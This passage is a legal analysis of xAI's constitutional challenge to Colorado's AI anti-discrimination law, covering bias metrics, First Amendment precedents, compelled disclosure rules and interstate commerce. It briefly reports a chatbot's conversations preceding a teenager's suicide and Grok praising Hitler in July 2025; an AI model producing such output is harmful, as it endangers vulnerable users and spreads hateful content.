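This example is easy because rowing doesn't predict performance. Removing a feature that did would make the tool less accurate, so the company would have a reason to keep it. People may also disagree about what an unbiased result would be. Rozado points out that measures of fairness can conflict when groups differ in the share of their members who are qualified. Suppose 50 of 100 applicants in one group would do the job well, and 25 of 100 in another. A tool selects 80 percent of the good candidates and 20 percent of the bad ones in both groups. In the first group it selects 40 good candidates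 and 10 bad ones, so 80 percent of its choices are right. In the second it selects 20 good ones and 15 bad ones, so only 57 percent are right. Good candidates have the same chance of being selected in either group, but the tool's choices are less reliable in the second. A stricter standard for the second group could fix that, but good candidates in that group would then be rejected more often.

xAI is therefore on firm ground when it says that researchers disagree about how to measure bias. A duty of reasonable care does not require a company to satisfy every measure at once, but it does leave the company to guess which ones the attorney general will care about.

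### Would xAI have had to retrain Grok?

xAI says that "every technique" for meeting the duty of care requires changing the training data, the model's architecture or its fine-tuning. The same paragraph of its complaint then lists another technique, which is to change the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before each conversation. A new prompt leaves the trained model as it was. (xAI also argues that prompts express its views, which matters for its speech claim.)

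xAI cannot use some of the other methods. A language model has no list of features from which a developer can delete rowing. The nearest equivalent is to delete the line about rowing from the résumé, which usually only the customer can do. In the instructions that the 2024 law required, xAI could still tell customers to remove names before uploading files, to score applicants one at a time rather than side by side, and to check the results by group. Rozado also recommends removing names and checking results by group.

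Nobody knows whether prompts and instructions would have counted as reasonable care. They might have been enough for a small bias that a prompt reliably removes. If xAI's own tests had shown a large bias that no prompt removed, the attorney general could have argued that a careful developer would retrain the model or stop offering it for that use.

The Justice Department's description of deployers fits some methods much better than others. Separate cut-offs are certainly "demographic-conscious". A company can run matched tests with invented applicants without knowing any real applicant's race, although it still has to think about race when it designs them. Some repairs do not involve race at all, such as adding up the applicants' wages correctly in the Denver broker example.

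## Does a duty to prevent biased decisions interfere with a developer's speech?

xAI's first claim, Count I of its complaint, is that reducing bias in Grok means changing Grok's answers, and that those answers are protected speech. The First Amendment bars Congress from abridging the freedom of speech, and the Fourteenth extends the ban to the states. Colorado has not responded to the claim in court, but older cases about speech and discrimination suggest what a defense could look like.

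### From training data to strict scrutiny

xAI begins with how developers build a language model. They choose the texts it learns from. They write sample answers for it to imitate, or have people rank its answers, and they decide what the ranking should reward. They also write the system prompt and can add filters that block certain answers. xAI considers all of these choices editorial. In its example, a developer in Oklahoma City who dislikes the Denver Nuggets trains a model to name Shai Gilgeous-Alexander as the best basketball player instead of Denver's Nikola Jokić. xAI's own choices are more political. Its system prompt for Grok 4.1 told the model not to shy away from politically incorrect claims "as long as they are well substantiated".

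xAI argues that the duty of reasonable care would make it reverse choices like these and build Colorado's idea of fairness into Grok. The law required developers to give their customers documents describing the "appropriate mitigation" of bias, and xAI infers from this that lawmakers expected developers to alter their models.

xAI also argues on behalf of its users, who have a right to receive information as well as to speak. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held back communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee asked for it. The foreign authors had no First Amendment rights, but the American readers did. By the same reasoning, xAI says, people have a right to Grok's unaltered answers even if no human being wrote them.

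xAI also argues that the law restricted speech because of its subject. Courts presume that such laws are unconstitutional. xAI points out that the law would have imposed no duty of care when Grok discussed protein folding, but would have imposed one when it discussed applications for jobs, credit or housing. Courts are even harsher on laws that favor one opinion over another, which lawyers call viewpoint discrimination. xAI argues that the diversity exception did this, because Colorado would have tolerated disparities that increase diversity and penalized others.

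If xAI is right about any of this, strict scrutiny applies, and xAI says the law fails it. xAI argues that the law was too broad because it covered unintended disparities and trivial uses of AI, but also too narrow because it permitted discrimination for the sake of diversity. It also argues that Colorado could have enforced its existing civil-rights laws instead.

### Is building a model a form of speech?

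xAI's precedents show that new technology gets the same protection as old. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children because games communicate ideas, as books and films do. But people had written the scenes that California objected to. *Brown* leaves open whether a company is speaking when its software produces a sentence that nobody at the company wrote or expected.

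*Hurley* (1995) concerned the organizers of a St. Patrick's Day parade in Boston, who did not want a gay and lesbian group to march under its own banner. Massachusetts courts ordered them to admit the group under a law against discrimination in public accommodations. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed, because a parade is a form of expression and the order changed its message. The decision helps xAI because the organizers kept their rights even though they had let in almost everyone else and had no single message of their own. But the Court also said that such anti-discrimination laws do not generally violate the First Amendment. It objected to Massachusetts applying its law to the parade's expression itself.

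Colorado lost a similar case in *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023). A web designer wanted to make wedding websites, but not for same-sex couples, and the Court held that the state could not force her to create messages she disagreed with. Inserra (2026), who works at the libertarian Cato Institute, writes in *xAI Sues Over Yet Another Colorado Law That Threatens Free Expression* that an AI developer's decisions about what its tool will generate are expressive in the same way. But Colorado had accepted, as Inserra acknowledges, that the designer's work was expressive, and it has made no such concession about Grok.

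xAI's most recent major precedent is the Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), about Florida and Texas laws that limited how large platforms could remove, demote or label posts. The Court explained that Facebook and YouTube exercise protected editorial judgment when they apply their own standards to their main feeds. A state may not interfere just to produce a better balance of opinion. xAI can fairly compare Grok's instructions on political questions to those standards.

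However, the Court did not strike down either law. It sent both cases back because the lower courts had considered only the best-known feeds and had ignored services such as direct messaging. To defeat a whole law on speech grounds, a challenger must show that it has a substantial number of unconstitutional applications compared with its legitimate ones. That standard is a problem for xAI, which asks the judge to declare the 2024 law unconstitutional as well as to protect xAI from it. The law also covered software that predicts loan defaults and generates no text. xAI's remark that the particulars of Grok's design are "irrelevant to this lawsuit" also looks unwise after *Moody*, since a judge would probably want to know which of xAI's choices are expressive.

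*Moody* also protects a company only if it is engaged in its own expression. Midpage's case summary, *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC*, contrasts this with a 1980 decision in which a shopping center's owner had to let people hand out pamphlets there because running the center was not expressive.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the majority opinion but wrote separately about algorithms. In a passage quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog by law professors, she imagines a platform that tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and lets the tool decide which posts those are. She asks whether a human being has then made an expressive choice. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) argues elsewhere that platforms have the same broad power over curated feeds as newspapers have over their pages, but calls her doubts a complication. *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class*, by the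 privacy group EPIC, gives her narrower view as much weight as the main opinion, which needed her vote. Hyperdimensional's *Is AI in Trouble at the Supreme Court?* concludes that the law is unclear for an algorithm that mostly follows users' preferences but also enforces a platform's rules.

Her question applies even more directly to Grok. People at xAI chose the instruction about politically incorrect claims, and a state order to delete it would raise serious constitutional problems. But nobody at xAI decides what Grok will write about a particular mortgage applicant, just as presumably nobody there wanted it to praise Hitler in July 2025.

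xAI goes too far when it says that "every choice" it makes in developing Grok is expressive. One of its own examples shows why. A blogger asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a gas station 100 feet away to get gas for a car. Grok answered that the user should drive, and the other three recommended walking. xAI suspects "eco-bias". It is more likely that the three models overlooked the need to bring the car. A wrong answer of this kind does not express anyone's opinion, and neither does a misread tax return.

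### What courts have said about AI output

The leading case so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. FIRE, a free-speech group that supported Character Technologies, describes the case as the first of its kind in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. A mother sued after her 14-year-old son killed himself, blaming his conversations with a chatbot modeled on a *Game of Thrones* character. The company argued that the First Amendment barred her claims. It compared its chatbots to the characters that players talk to in video games, according to Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025).

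Judge Anne Conway of the federal trial court in Orlando rejected that argument on May 21, 2025. She wrote that the company had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", according to Courthouse News. She wanted to know how a chatbot resembles the media that courts already protect. Bambauer notes in *AI, Free Speech, and Duty* that Conway let almost all of the mother's claims go forward.

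Conway was "not prepared" to hold "at this stage" that AI output was speech, though some accounts wrongly say she held that it was not. She also allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive the chatbots' "speech", according to the Free Speech Center. That second ruling helps xAI, which makes the same argument for Grok's users. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed either ruling. A judge in Denver would not have to follow them.

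Critics quickly attacked the decision. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, called it a mistake. FIRE argued in a brief that Conway had broken with a long tradition of applying the First Amendment to new media. The critics have a good point about chatbots in general. If a state banned chatbots from criticizing its governor, it would suppress ideas that people want to read, and it would hardly matter who or what wrote the sentences. xAI also does more than Character Technologies did to explain how its choices shape the output, which is what Conway had asked for.

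Two rulings from 2026 went against technology companies, though neither was about a chatbot's answers. In March, a federal court in California found that xAI was unlikely to win its challenge to a law on disclosing training data, which the court treated as a rule about commercial speech (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). In August, TikTok, Meta and Google failed to block California's rules on personalized feeds, part of a law meant to protect children from social-media addiction (Davila, 2026, *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*). They had argued that the rules burden their own speech and their users', so presenting an algorithm as speech evidently does not guarantee a win.

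### Regulating decisions rather than conversation

xAI could establish that Grok's answers are speech and still lose. Governments may regulate conduct even when this affects what people say along the way, and discrimination in hiring, lending and housing is conduct.

*Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006) is a common starting point. Congress had threatened to cut federal funds to universities whose law schools did not give military recruiters the same access as other employers. The law schools objected to the military's exclusion of openly gay people, and complained that they would have to send out notices on the recruiters' behalf. The Supreme Court ruled against them without dissent. It explained that a ban on race discrimination in hiring requires an employer to take down a sign reading "White Applicants Only", but that this does not make the ban a regulation of speech.

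*Pittsburgh Press* (1973) is closer to xAI's situation because the defendant was a third party that helped employers. The newspaper printed job advertisements under separate headings for men and women, which violated a city ordinance against sex discrimination. It defended the layout as an editorial judgment. The Supreme Court upheld the city's order 5–4. It reasoned that the advertisements were commercial, the hiring practices they promoted were illegal, and the choice of headings had no more protection than the advertisements. The newspaper remained free to publish its opinions about the ordinance or women at work.

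A passage in *R.A.V. v. St. Paul* (1992), which xAI cites for its viewpoint argument, helps Colorado. The Court struck down a city ordinance against cross burning and similar displays because it punished only threatening or abusive messages on certain subjects, such as race and religion. But the Court added that sexually insulting words at work can violate Title VII, the federal ban on employment discrimination, because a law aimed at conduct may restrict some speech incidentally.

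Colorado's main duties also depended on whether AI was used in decisions about people. If a user asked Grok whether affirmative action is fair, or which groups default on loans most often, the duty to guard against algorithmic discrimination would not have applied, because the answer would not be used to decide anyone's mortgage. The duty might have applied if a Denver broker asked Grok to summarize an applicant's income, because of how the broker would use the summary.

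That summary resembles a credit report. Federal law has long required credit bureaus to follow reasonable procedures to make their reports as accurate as possible. In *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), the Supreme Court gave reduced protection to a credit agency's false report that a builder was bankrupt, because the report went to a few paying subscribers and did not concern any public issue. A duty of care for reports about individuals is therefore nothing new. (Accuracy is a less controversial goal than avoiding disparities, however, and xAI would surely emphasize the difference.)

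Supporters of xAI worry that the law will make developers too cautious. Inserra expects them to restrict lawful speech to avoid any output that Colorado might consider discriminatory. He quotes Greg Lukianoff, the head of FIRE, who calls AI systems "the new libraries" and fears that they will give the answer least likely to get their makers sued. The library comparison suits Grok much better as a chatbot than as a tool for screening tenants. But both uses rely on the same model, so retraining it to make decisions about hiring or housing fairer might also change its answers about politics.

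This spillover is a real concern, though separate prompts and instructions for business customers might avoid much of it. Count I does not mention the law's exemption for obligations that would adversely affect free speech. Courts are reluctant to let such a general exemption save a law that otherwise restricts speech, because nobody can tell in advance what it covers. The exemption would still give a judge a reason to read the duty of care narrowly.

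### What *Chiles v. Salazar* adds

Nine days before xAI sued, Colorado lost another speech case at the Supreme Court, *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), by eight votes to one. The decision bears directly on the defense that a law regulates only conduct, though Count I does not cite it. A licensed counselor challenged Colorado's ban on "conversion therapy" for minors, meaning attempts to change their sexual orientation or gender identity. She only talked with her clients and used no drugs or physical treatment. Colorado argued that it was regulating medical treatment and that any effect on speech was incidental.

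The Court disagreed. It does not matter, Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for the majority, that a law mostly regulates conduct if the state applies it to speech alone. A state can call its restriction on speech incidental in either of two situations:

- The law restricts the speech only because it is integrally related to unlawful conduct, such as an offer to sell illegal goods.
- The law restricts an expressive act for reasons unrelated to its message. A ban on outdoor fires, for example, may also stop someone from burning a flag in protest.

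The first of these fits Colorado's AI law fairly well if "unlawful" in the law's definition of algorithmic discrimination means unlawful under other anti-discrimination laws. Grok's summary would then matter only because it contributed to a rejection that was already illegal. On xAI's broader reading, the law also penalized disparities that no other law forbids, which would make this defense against the speech claim much weaker.

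xAI could find other support in *Chiles*. Colorado had compared its therapy ban to malpractice law, which also holds professionals liable for bad advice. The Court answered that a malpractice plaintiff must prove an injury caused by a breach of duty, and that strict requirements of this kind leave room for speech. The 2024 AI law had a duty of care too, but the attorney general could have enforced it without showing that anyone had lost a job or a loan. xAI could also say that Grok, like the counselor, produces only words.

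The counselor's clients in *Chiles* could lawfully try to change their own behavior, and Colorado objected to her advice. By contrast, a lender that unlawfully rejects applicants because of race harms other people, who never agreed to take part in the conversation. *Chiles* makes it harder to defend the AI law as a regulation of conduct, but because of this difference, it does not rule that defense out.

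Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, agreed with the result and considered the therapy ban an easy case because it allowed counselors to express one view and forbade the opposite one. She wrote that a law restricting a subject without taking sides would be harder, and that the Court has sometimes relaxed its scrutiny when it saw no real danger that the government was suppressing ideas. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, arguing that rules for professionals inevitably favor some views because their purpose is "competence, not debate", a phrase quoted in Law360's *How Litigants Are Testing Conversion Therapy Ruling's Scope*.

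### Did Colorado single out a subject or a viewpoint?

xAI's argument about subject matter proves too much. The federal Fair Housing Act covers housing but not protein folding, and nobody concludes from this that it censors conversations about houses. Colorado's list of fields similarly described kinds of decisions. The sentence "she earned $52,000 last year" falls under the law if a lender relies on it, but not if the woman herself uses it to plan her budget.

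xAI replies that the attorney general would have had to examine Grok's output to find a violation. It quotes a 2021 decision of the federal appeals court for Colorado and neighboring states, which calls this a hallmark of laws based on content. A year later, however, the Supreme Court considered an ordinance in Austin, Texas, that treated billboards differently if they advertised something located elsewhere. An inspector had to read the sign to apply the rule, but the Court held that this alone did not call for strict scrutiny, and it sent the case back for review under a less demanding test.

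The viewpoint argument is more serious, especially after *Chiles*. Inserra thinks Colorado repeated the mistake it made with therapists by approving one kind of discrimination and punishing the other. He adds that if Colorado can do this, a conservative state can impose the opposite preferences. The words "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination" do describe a purpose that many Americans dispute.

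But the exception depended on an employer's purpose in using AI, not its opinion of diversity. An employer who thought diversity programs were foolish could still have qualified by using AI solely to widen its pool of applicants, and praising diversity would not have exempted a tool that unlawfully rejected women. In *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993), the Supreme Court allowed longer sentences for attackers who choose their victims by race, and noted that anti-discrimination laws also depend on motive. If the 2024 law regulated conduct, the First Amendment probably allowed Colorado to treat uses of AI differently based on their purpose. The exception may still have violated equal protection, which is a separate claim.

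xAI might also win this argument and gain little. To show that the law is based on content, it quotes *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020). Political consultants had challenged a federal ban on robocalls because it exempted calls to collect government debts. The Supreme Court agreed that the exemption made the law unconstitutional, then removed the exemption and left the ban in force. The consultants still could not make their calls. Colorado law, too, generally favors saving the rest of a statute when one part is invalid. Without the diversity exception, xAI would have had the same duty of care as before, and it would have covered slightly more.

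### Could the law survive strict scrutiny?

Colorado would probably lose if strict scrutiny applied. The Supreme Court has called preventing discrimination a compelling interest, but the web designer in *303 Creative* won anyway. In *Brown*, the Court required California to identify an actual problem and show that violent games caused it. Colorado's legislature included no findings in the 2024 law, and most research on AI bias uses simulated decisions.

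The state would have a much better chance under intermediate scrutiny, which courts use for many laws that burden speech for reasons unrelated to its message. The state must show an important interest and avoid restricting much more speech than necessary. xAI maintains that the law fails this test too. Its clerkship spreadsheet shows that the definition was loose, but xAI ignores the word "unlawful" when it objects to the law's treatment of statistical imbalances.

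xAI's preferred alternative, enforcing existing civil-rights law, is also less complete than it sounds. Those laws mainly bind employers, lenders and landlords. In *Chiles*'s terms, they catch the unlawful conduct itself, but often only after someone has lost a job or a loan. A Denver broker can be liable for a biased rejection without knowing how Grok produced the summary behind it. Only xAI can change the model, and the 2024 law would have given it a duty to look for the problem beforehand.

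## Can a state make developers publish how they handle bias?

The First Amendment protects a right to stay silent as well as a right to speak. In 1977 the Supreme Court held that New Hampshire could not punish a man for covering the state motto, "Live Free or Die", on his license plates. xAI relies on this right in Count II, which challenges the 2024 law's requirements that developers give documents to business customers, post a public statement on their websites and report to the attorney general. A report written by xAI is plainly speech, so the claim does not depend on whether Grok's answers are. Count II also matters more than Count I for the 2026 law, which relies mainly on notices and documentation.

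xAI quotes *Hurley*, a case about a parade, in which the Supreme Court said the right not to speak covers opinions as well as "statements of fact the speaker would rather avoid". Read literally, that would threaten laws requiring calorie counts on restaurant menus, but courts have not read it that broadly.

### The rule for facts in commerce

A law that makes someone say particular things normally faces strict scrutiny. Courts are more lenient about commercial speech, which roughly means speech connected with a sale. They usually apply an intermediate test from *Central Hudson* (1980), which requires the law to directly advance a substantial state interest without going further than necessary.

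The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, but didn't mention that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to disclose this. Under *Zauderer*, a state may require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in commercial speech if the requirement reasonably relates to a substantial interest and is not unduly burdensome. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) says that most disclosure laws survive this test.

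Courts disagree about when to apply the Zauderer test. Many apply it to product information generally, such as labels showing where meat comes from. xAI argues that the test covers only corrections to misleading advertisements, which Sokhansanj and Arnold describe as a minority position.

The requirement that a disclosure be "uncontroversial" has also become harder for states to meet since *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had ordered centers that counsel pregnant women against abortion to tell the women about state services that included abortion. The Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because abortion is a controversial topic. Lower courts have since rejected cancer warnings about glyphosate, a weedkiller, because scientists disagree about the risk. However, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, let a city require phone shops to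 warn customers about radiation guidelines.

### Why xAI says the lenient test does not apply

xAI argues that commercial speech only proposes a transaction, and that a document about bias testing offers nothing for sale. In close cases, courts also ask whether the speech is an advertisement, refers to a specific product or has an economic motive. xAI says none of these applies. Its claim about the product is doubtful, because the law required developers to provide documents about each high-risk system to the businesses that would use it. A mortgage broker could read them like a product manual before deciding whether to buy Grok.

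xAI also denies that the disclosures are purely factual. A developer would have had to apply Colorado's definition of algorithmic discrimination, predict risks and decide which remedies were appropriate. xAI contrasts this with disclosures that courts have accepted as factual, such as calorie counts and instructions for using and disposing of products safely. But the 2024 law required instructions too, along with summaries of the types of training data. xAI does not explain what is subjective about those, although it asks the judge to strike down the disclosure provisions as a group.

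The word "unlawful" in the definition helps Colorado less here than it does against Count I. If the word refers to other anti-discrimination laws, xAI would not have had to endorse a new theory of fairness, but it would have had to predict which disparities a court would find illegal, which is a legal opinion.

Finally, xAI argues that the disclosures would make it take sides in an ongoing dispute over what counts as discrimination. It rejects Colorado's view that the term can exclude efforts to increase diversity. It also cites surveys of research that list dozens of ways to measure bias, and pending lawsuits over software that screens job applicants and tenants.

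Researchers disagree about bias, but that does not make every statement about it controversial. Two experts may disagree about whether a lender should compare approval rates or error rates and still agree on what xAI measured and what number it got.

### Could Colorado test Grok itself?

As a less restrictive alternative, xAI suggests that the state test AI models for discriminatory results and publish its findings. The company points out that the federal government has a similar plan for the Commerce Department to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points.

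Whether a state needs developers to report on bias is partly a practical question. Gao and colleagues ran their hiring experiment on Grok 4.1 Fast without needing a bias report from xAI. But a test like theirs can't show what xAI trained the model on, which fixes the company tried, or what customers have told it about real applicants. The state would also have to repeat the tests for each new model and each important use.

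xAI adds that "functionally identical information" is already available from companies and researchers. Its example from its own work does not support this very well. It cites reports on two versions of Grok for their tests of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whatever the user suggests. Those tests cannot tell a lender whether Grok treats Black and white borrowers alike.

Even so, Colorado would probably lose this argument under strict scrutiny. In the violent video games case, the Supreme Court held that filling a "modest gap" in existing protection is not a compelling interest. In 2025, a judge in the same Denver court ruled against Weiser partly because Colorado could have spread its message without making companies do so.

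### Warnings and risk reports

That case was *NetChoice v. Weiser*, about a separate Colorado law that required large social media platforms to give users under 18 information about how social media affects the developing brain and young people's health. A platform could comply by showing a pop-up when a user had spent an hour on it in a day or was using it between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., and repeating it at least every 30 minutes. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta, X and YouTube, sued before the law took effect.

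Judge William Martínez blocked Colorado's requirement that platforms show warnings to minors in the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025). Weiser had defended the warnings as factual statements in a commercial relationship. Martínez concluded that they would make platforms "opine" on a question of social, political and scientific concern. He reasoned that the warnings didn't advertise anything or describe a particular product, and that the platforms had an economic reason not to give them. He therefore applied strict scrutiny. He wrote that Colorado could have informed minors itself or encouraged platforms to do so voluntarily.

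xAI can fairly cite this decision, though another judge in Denver does not have to follow it. A developer's statement that its product may discriminate is also unflattering, and also calls for judgment. But Martínez chose the level of scrutiny by looking at the message the state required, rather than at the platforms' business as a whole. That approach could help Colorado with the documents for customers, which describe one product to the businesses that use it.

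Colorado would gain little by arguing that xAI could choose its own words and say it disagrees with the state's definition. Weiser made a similar argument about the social-media warnings, and Martínez gave it no weight because the platforms still had to speak.

The Ninth Circuit's 2024 decision in *NetChoice v. Bonta* involved a law even more like Colorado's. California had required online businesses to report on any risk that their data practices posed to children, plan how to reduce it, and give the reports to the attorney general on request. The court blocked the requirement because it called for "highly subjective opinions about content-related harms to children". Colorado's 2024 law likewise required companies to identify risks, describe what they had done about them and show the documents to the attorney general.

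The decision could also help xAI challenge Colorado's disclosure provisions as a whole, which is difficult after *Moody*. The Ninth Circuit allowed such a challenge because every covered business had to give an opinion on the same kind of risk. xAI could argue that Colorado requires the same of every developer of a high-risk system.

In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, also from 2024, the Ninth Circuit considered a California requirement that social-media companies report how they handled categories chosen by the state, including hate speech, racism and misinformation. A lower court had approved the requirement under *Zauderer*. The appeals court applied strict scrutiny and blocked it, because it made companies discuss intensely debated topics in the state's terms. As Sokhansanj and Arnold recount, the court suggested that California could still make companies publish their terms of service and existing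 moderation policies.

Colorado can reasonably distinguish both Ninth Circuit decisions. They concerned material that people may lawfully post or read, and a company that has to label such material harmful may feel pressure to remove it. But a state may forbid discrimination in lending altogether. This distinction is stronger for a scoring tool that only lenders use than for Grok, where the effects could extend to ordinary conversations.

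### xAI's own case in California

The ruling most favorable to Colorado came in a case that xAI brought. A California law, Assembly Bill 2013, requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must cover 12 topics, including where the data came from, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and whether they contain personal information. xAI sued in December 2025, and Judge Jesus Bernal refused a preliminary injunction on March 4, 2026.

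*California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) quotes Bernal's reasoning, which differs from xAI's view of commercial speech. He wrote that a disclosure can be commercial even if it proposes no sale, as long as it informs people about an actual or potential one. For example, training data can help a customer judge whether a model suits a medical or scientific task. He was inclined to think the summaries were factual and uncontroversial, but he chose the stricter *Central Hudson* test because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. Under that test, xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning but had not shown that it was likely to.

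If a Denver judge accepted Bernal's definition, Colorado's documents for customers would very likely be commercial speech. Another part of his reasoning is less helpful to Colorado. xAI had argued that California's real aim was to remove biased data and so influence what models say. Bernal replied that the talk of bias came from a supporter of the bill, and that nothing in the statute suggested such a plan. LawAI, a research institute, notes that California's statute does not require reporting on bias or on measures against it. Colorado's 2024 law required both and imposed a duty to reduce the risk.

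xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reports. California's attorney general answered that the summaries are "classic commercial speech", a phrase quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The judges heard the case on November 18, and one of them, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. They had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. The law remains in force in the meantime. Whatever they decide will not bind the Denver court, which belongs to a different circuit.

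The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, filed a brief opposing xAI in July. According to the institute's summary, *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a few large companies control what outsiders know about how AI systems work and how they affect the information people see. Disclosure laws, it says, can break that control and help people make decisions as consumers and citizens. The institute therefore wants courts to apply a relaxed standard to laws that promote the flow of accurate information about commercial products. It sees no sign that California's summaries would unduly burden xAI's speech.

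If Colorado makes xAI disclose what a model was trained on, customers gain information and xAI can still say whatever else it wants. This is a good argument against treating every compelled disclosure as an attack on free speech. It is harder to apply to a developer's prediction that its product will discriminate, because people may disagree about whether the prediction is accurate.

Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a victory for xAI under strict scrutiny could endanger nearly any disclosure law. That would require a very broad ruling, and the Ninth Circuit recently treated some kinds of disclosure differently from others. On November 9, 2026, it let California require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. It found that requiring reports on indirect emissions, such as those of suppliers, or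 on the financial risks of climate change probably violates the First Amendment (Morrison Foerster, *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place*, 2026). The decision suggests that a state can more easily require a company to disclose records of its own activities than its assessment of future risks.

### Which disclosures are safest?

Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts about a product rather than judgments, and they say that requiring assessments of possible bias is hard to defend. Colorado's 2024 law required both facts and judgments. The invented sentences below show what xAI might have written for the Denver mortgage broker.

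| Subject | What xAI might have written | Risk of losing in court |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | "Check every income figure against the original pay slip." | Low |
| Training data | "We used public web pages, licensed text and synthetic data." | Low |
| Tests | "We compared 5,000 pairs of loan files that differed only in the name. The income figures differed in 40." | Moderate |
| Repairs | "We changed the system prompt to reduce these differences." | Moderate |
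| Predicted discrimination | "Grok may cause algorithmic discrimination against Latino applicants." | High |

The sentences about tests and repairs record what xAI did, so Colorado could defend them as facts. They are riskier than the instructions because the state chose the subject and having to describe repairs pressures a company to make some. The last sentence requires xAI to apply a contested legal term to its own product and predict a harm.

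The audience also affects whether a disclosure counts as commercial speech. Documents for customers are the most closely connected to a sale, and the public website statement is less so. The 90-day reports to the attorney general are the hardest to call commercial speech, although governments have long required carmakers and other manufacturers to report dangerous defects. Colorado could have made these reports legally safer by asking developers only to pass on what customers had told them. For example, "A broker reports that Grok understates income from part-time jobs" is a factual statement, and the attorney general could have decided whether it amounted to discrimination.

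## Did the law reach too far beyond Colorado, or leave its terms too vague?

xAI makes three more claims that do not depend on free speech. Count III is that Colorado tried to regulate what happens in other states, Count IV is that the 2024 law put too heavy a burden on the national market, and Count V is that companies could not tell what it required. Count III is the strongest, because the law had no limit on where a decision took place. But if xAI won on that count alone, a judge would probably block the law only for decisions made outside Colorado.

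### A Colorado patient in another state

The law protected "consumers", defined as Colorado residents. It did not require the resident to be in Colorado, or the decision to be made there. xAI gives the example of a health-care company that has no offices in Colorado and buys Grok from xAI in California. A Colorado resident visits one of the company's clinics in another state, where the staff use Grok to make a medical decision about her. xAI says this single decision would expose xAI to liability under Colorado law.

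xAI exaggerates its liability. The clinic's decision might have made Grok a high-risk system, but xAI would have been liable only if it had failed in one of its duties. xAI also says it would have been liable however unforeseeable the discrimination was, but the duty of care covered only known or reasonably foreseeable risks. The clinic would have had no duties under the law unless it did business in Colorado. Even so, Colorado would have been regulating a product sold and used in another state because a patient lived in Colorado.

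The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. The Supreme Court has long inferred from this that states may not unduly restrict such commerce, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. This limit, known as the dormant Commerce Clause, is mainly meant to stop states from favoring their own businesses, which xAI does not accuse Colorado of doing.

Some older decisions suggested that a state also may not control commerce outside its borders, even if it treats everyone alike. Pork producers relied on them to challenge a California law that bans the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, wherever the farm is. California imports nearly all of its pork, so most of the cost fell on farmers elsewhere. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld the law. All nine justices rejected an "almost per se" rule against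 state laws that have the practical effect of controlling commerce outside the state, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023).

*Ross* defeats one part of xAI's argument, the objection that Colorado would regulate AI systems "developed entirely outside of Colorado". The farmers in that case also raised their pigs outside California. If xAI wants to sell Grok to a Denver mortgage broker, the Commerce Clause generally allows Colorado to set conditions on the sale, even if xAI has to change something in Palo Alto to meet them.

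The clinic is a harder case for Colorado because nobody sells or uses anything in the state. xAI relies on a footnote in *Ross* about a 1982 decision against an Illinois law on corporate takeovers. The Court explained that the Illinois law applied directly to deals made in other states by people with "no connection to the State", whereas California regulated only pork that companies chose to sell there. The justices did not settle when such direct regulation is unconstitutional, or which part of the Constitution forbids it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Territoriality Principle Without a Clause* points out that no clause expressly confines states to their own territory, and argues that the Court probably had not thought the question through. This may be why xAI cites several possible sources for the limit, including due process, the Tenth Amendment and the equal sovereignty of the states.

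The words "no connection to the State" are a problem for xAI. The law applied only to developers doing business in Colorado, and xAI says that it does business there and has many registered users in the state. NetChoice, which supports xAI, objects that the law would regulate developers with "no in-state presence". The law could have covered a developer without a Colorado office, but only if it did business in the state. xAI can answer that doing some business in a state does not subject everything a company does to that state's rules, just as a trucking company with a depot in Denver does not have to obey Colorado's speed limits in Texas.

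Colorado could also avoid much of the problem by reading its law narrowly. The Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose decisions bind the Denver court, accepted a narrow reading of a Kansas law in *Quik Payday, Inc. v. Stork* (Hartz, 2008). A Utah company without a Kansas license had made 3,079 short-term loans over the internet to people with Kansas addresses. The company argued that Kansas was regulating business in other states, since a Kansan might borrow from an office computer in Missouri. Kansas officials replied that they would not apply the law to such a loan. The court adopted their reading and upheld the law, noting that the company had no evidence of any loan made entirely outside Kansas.

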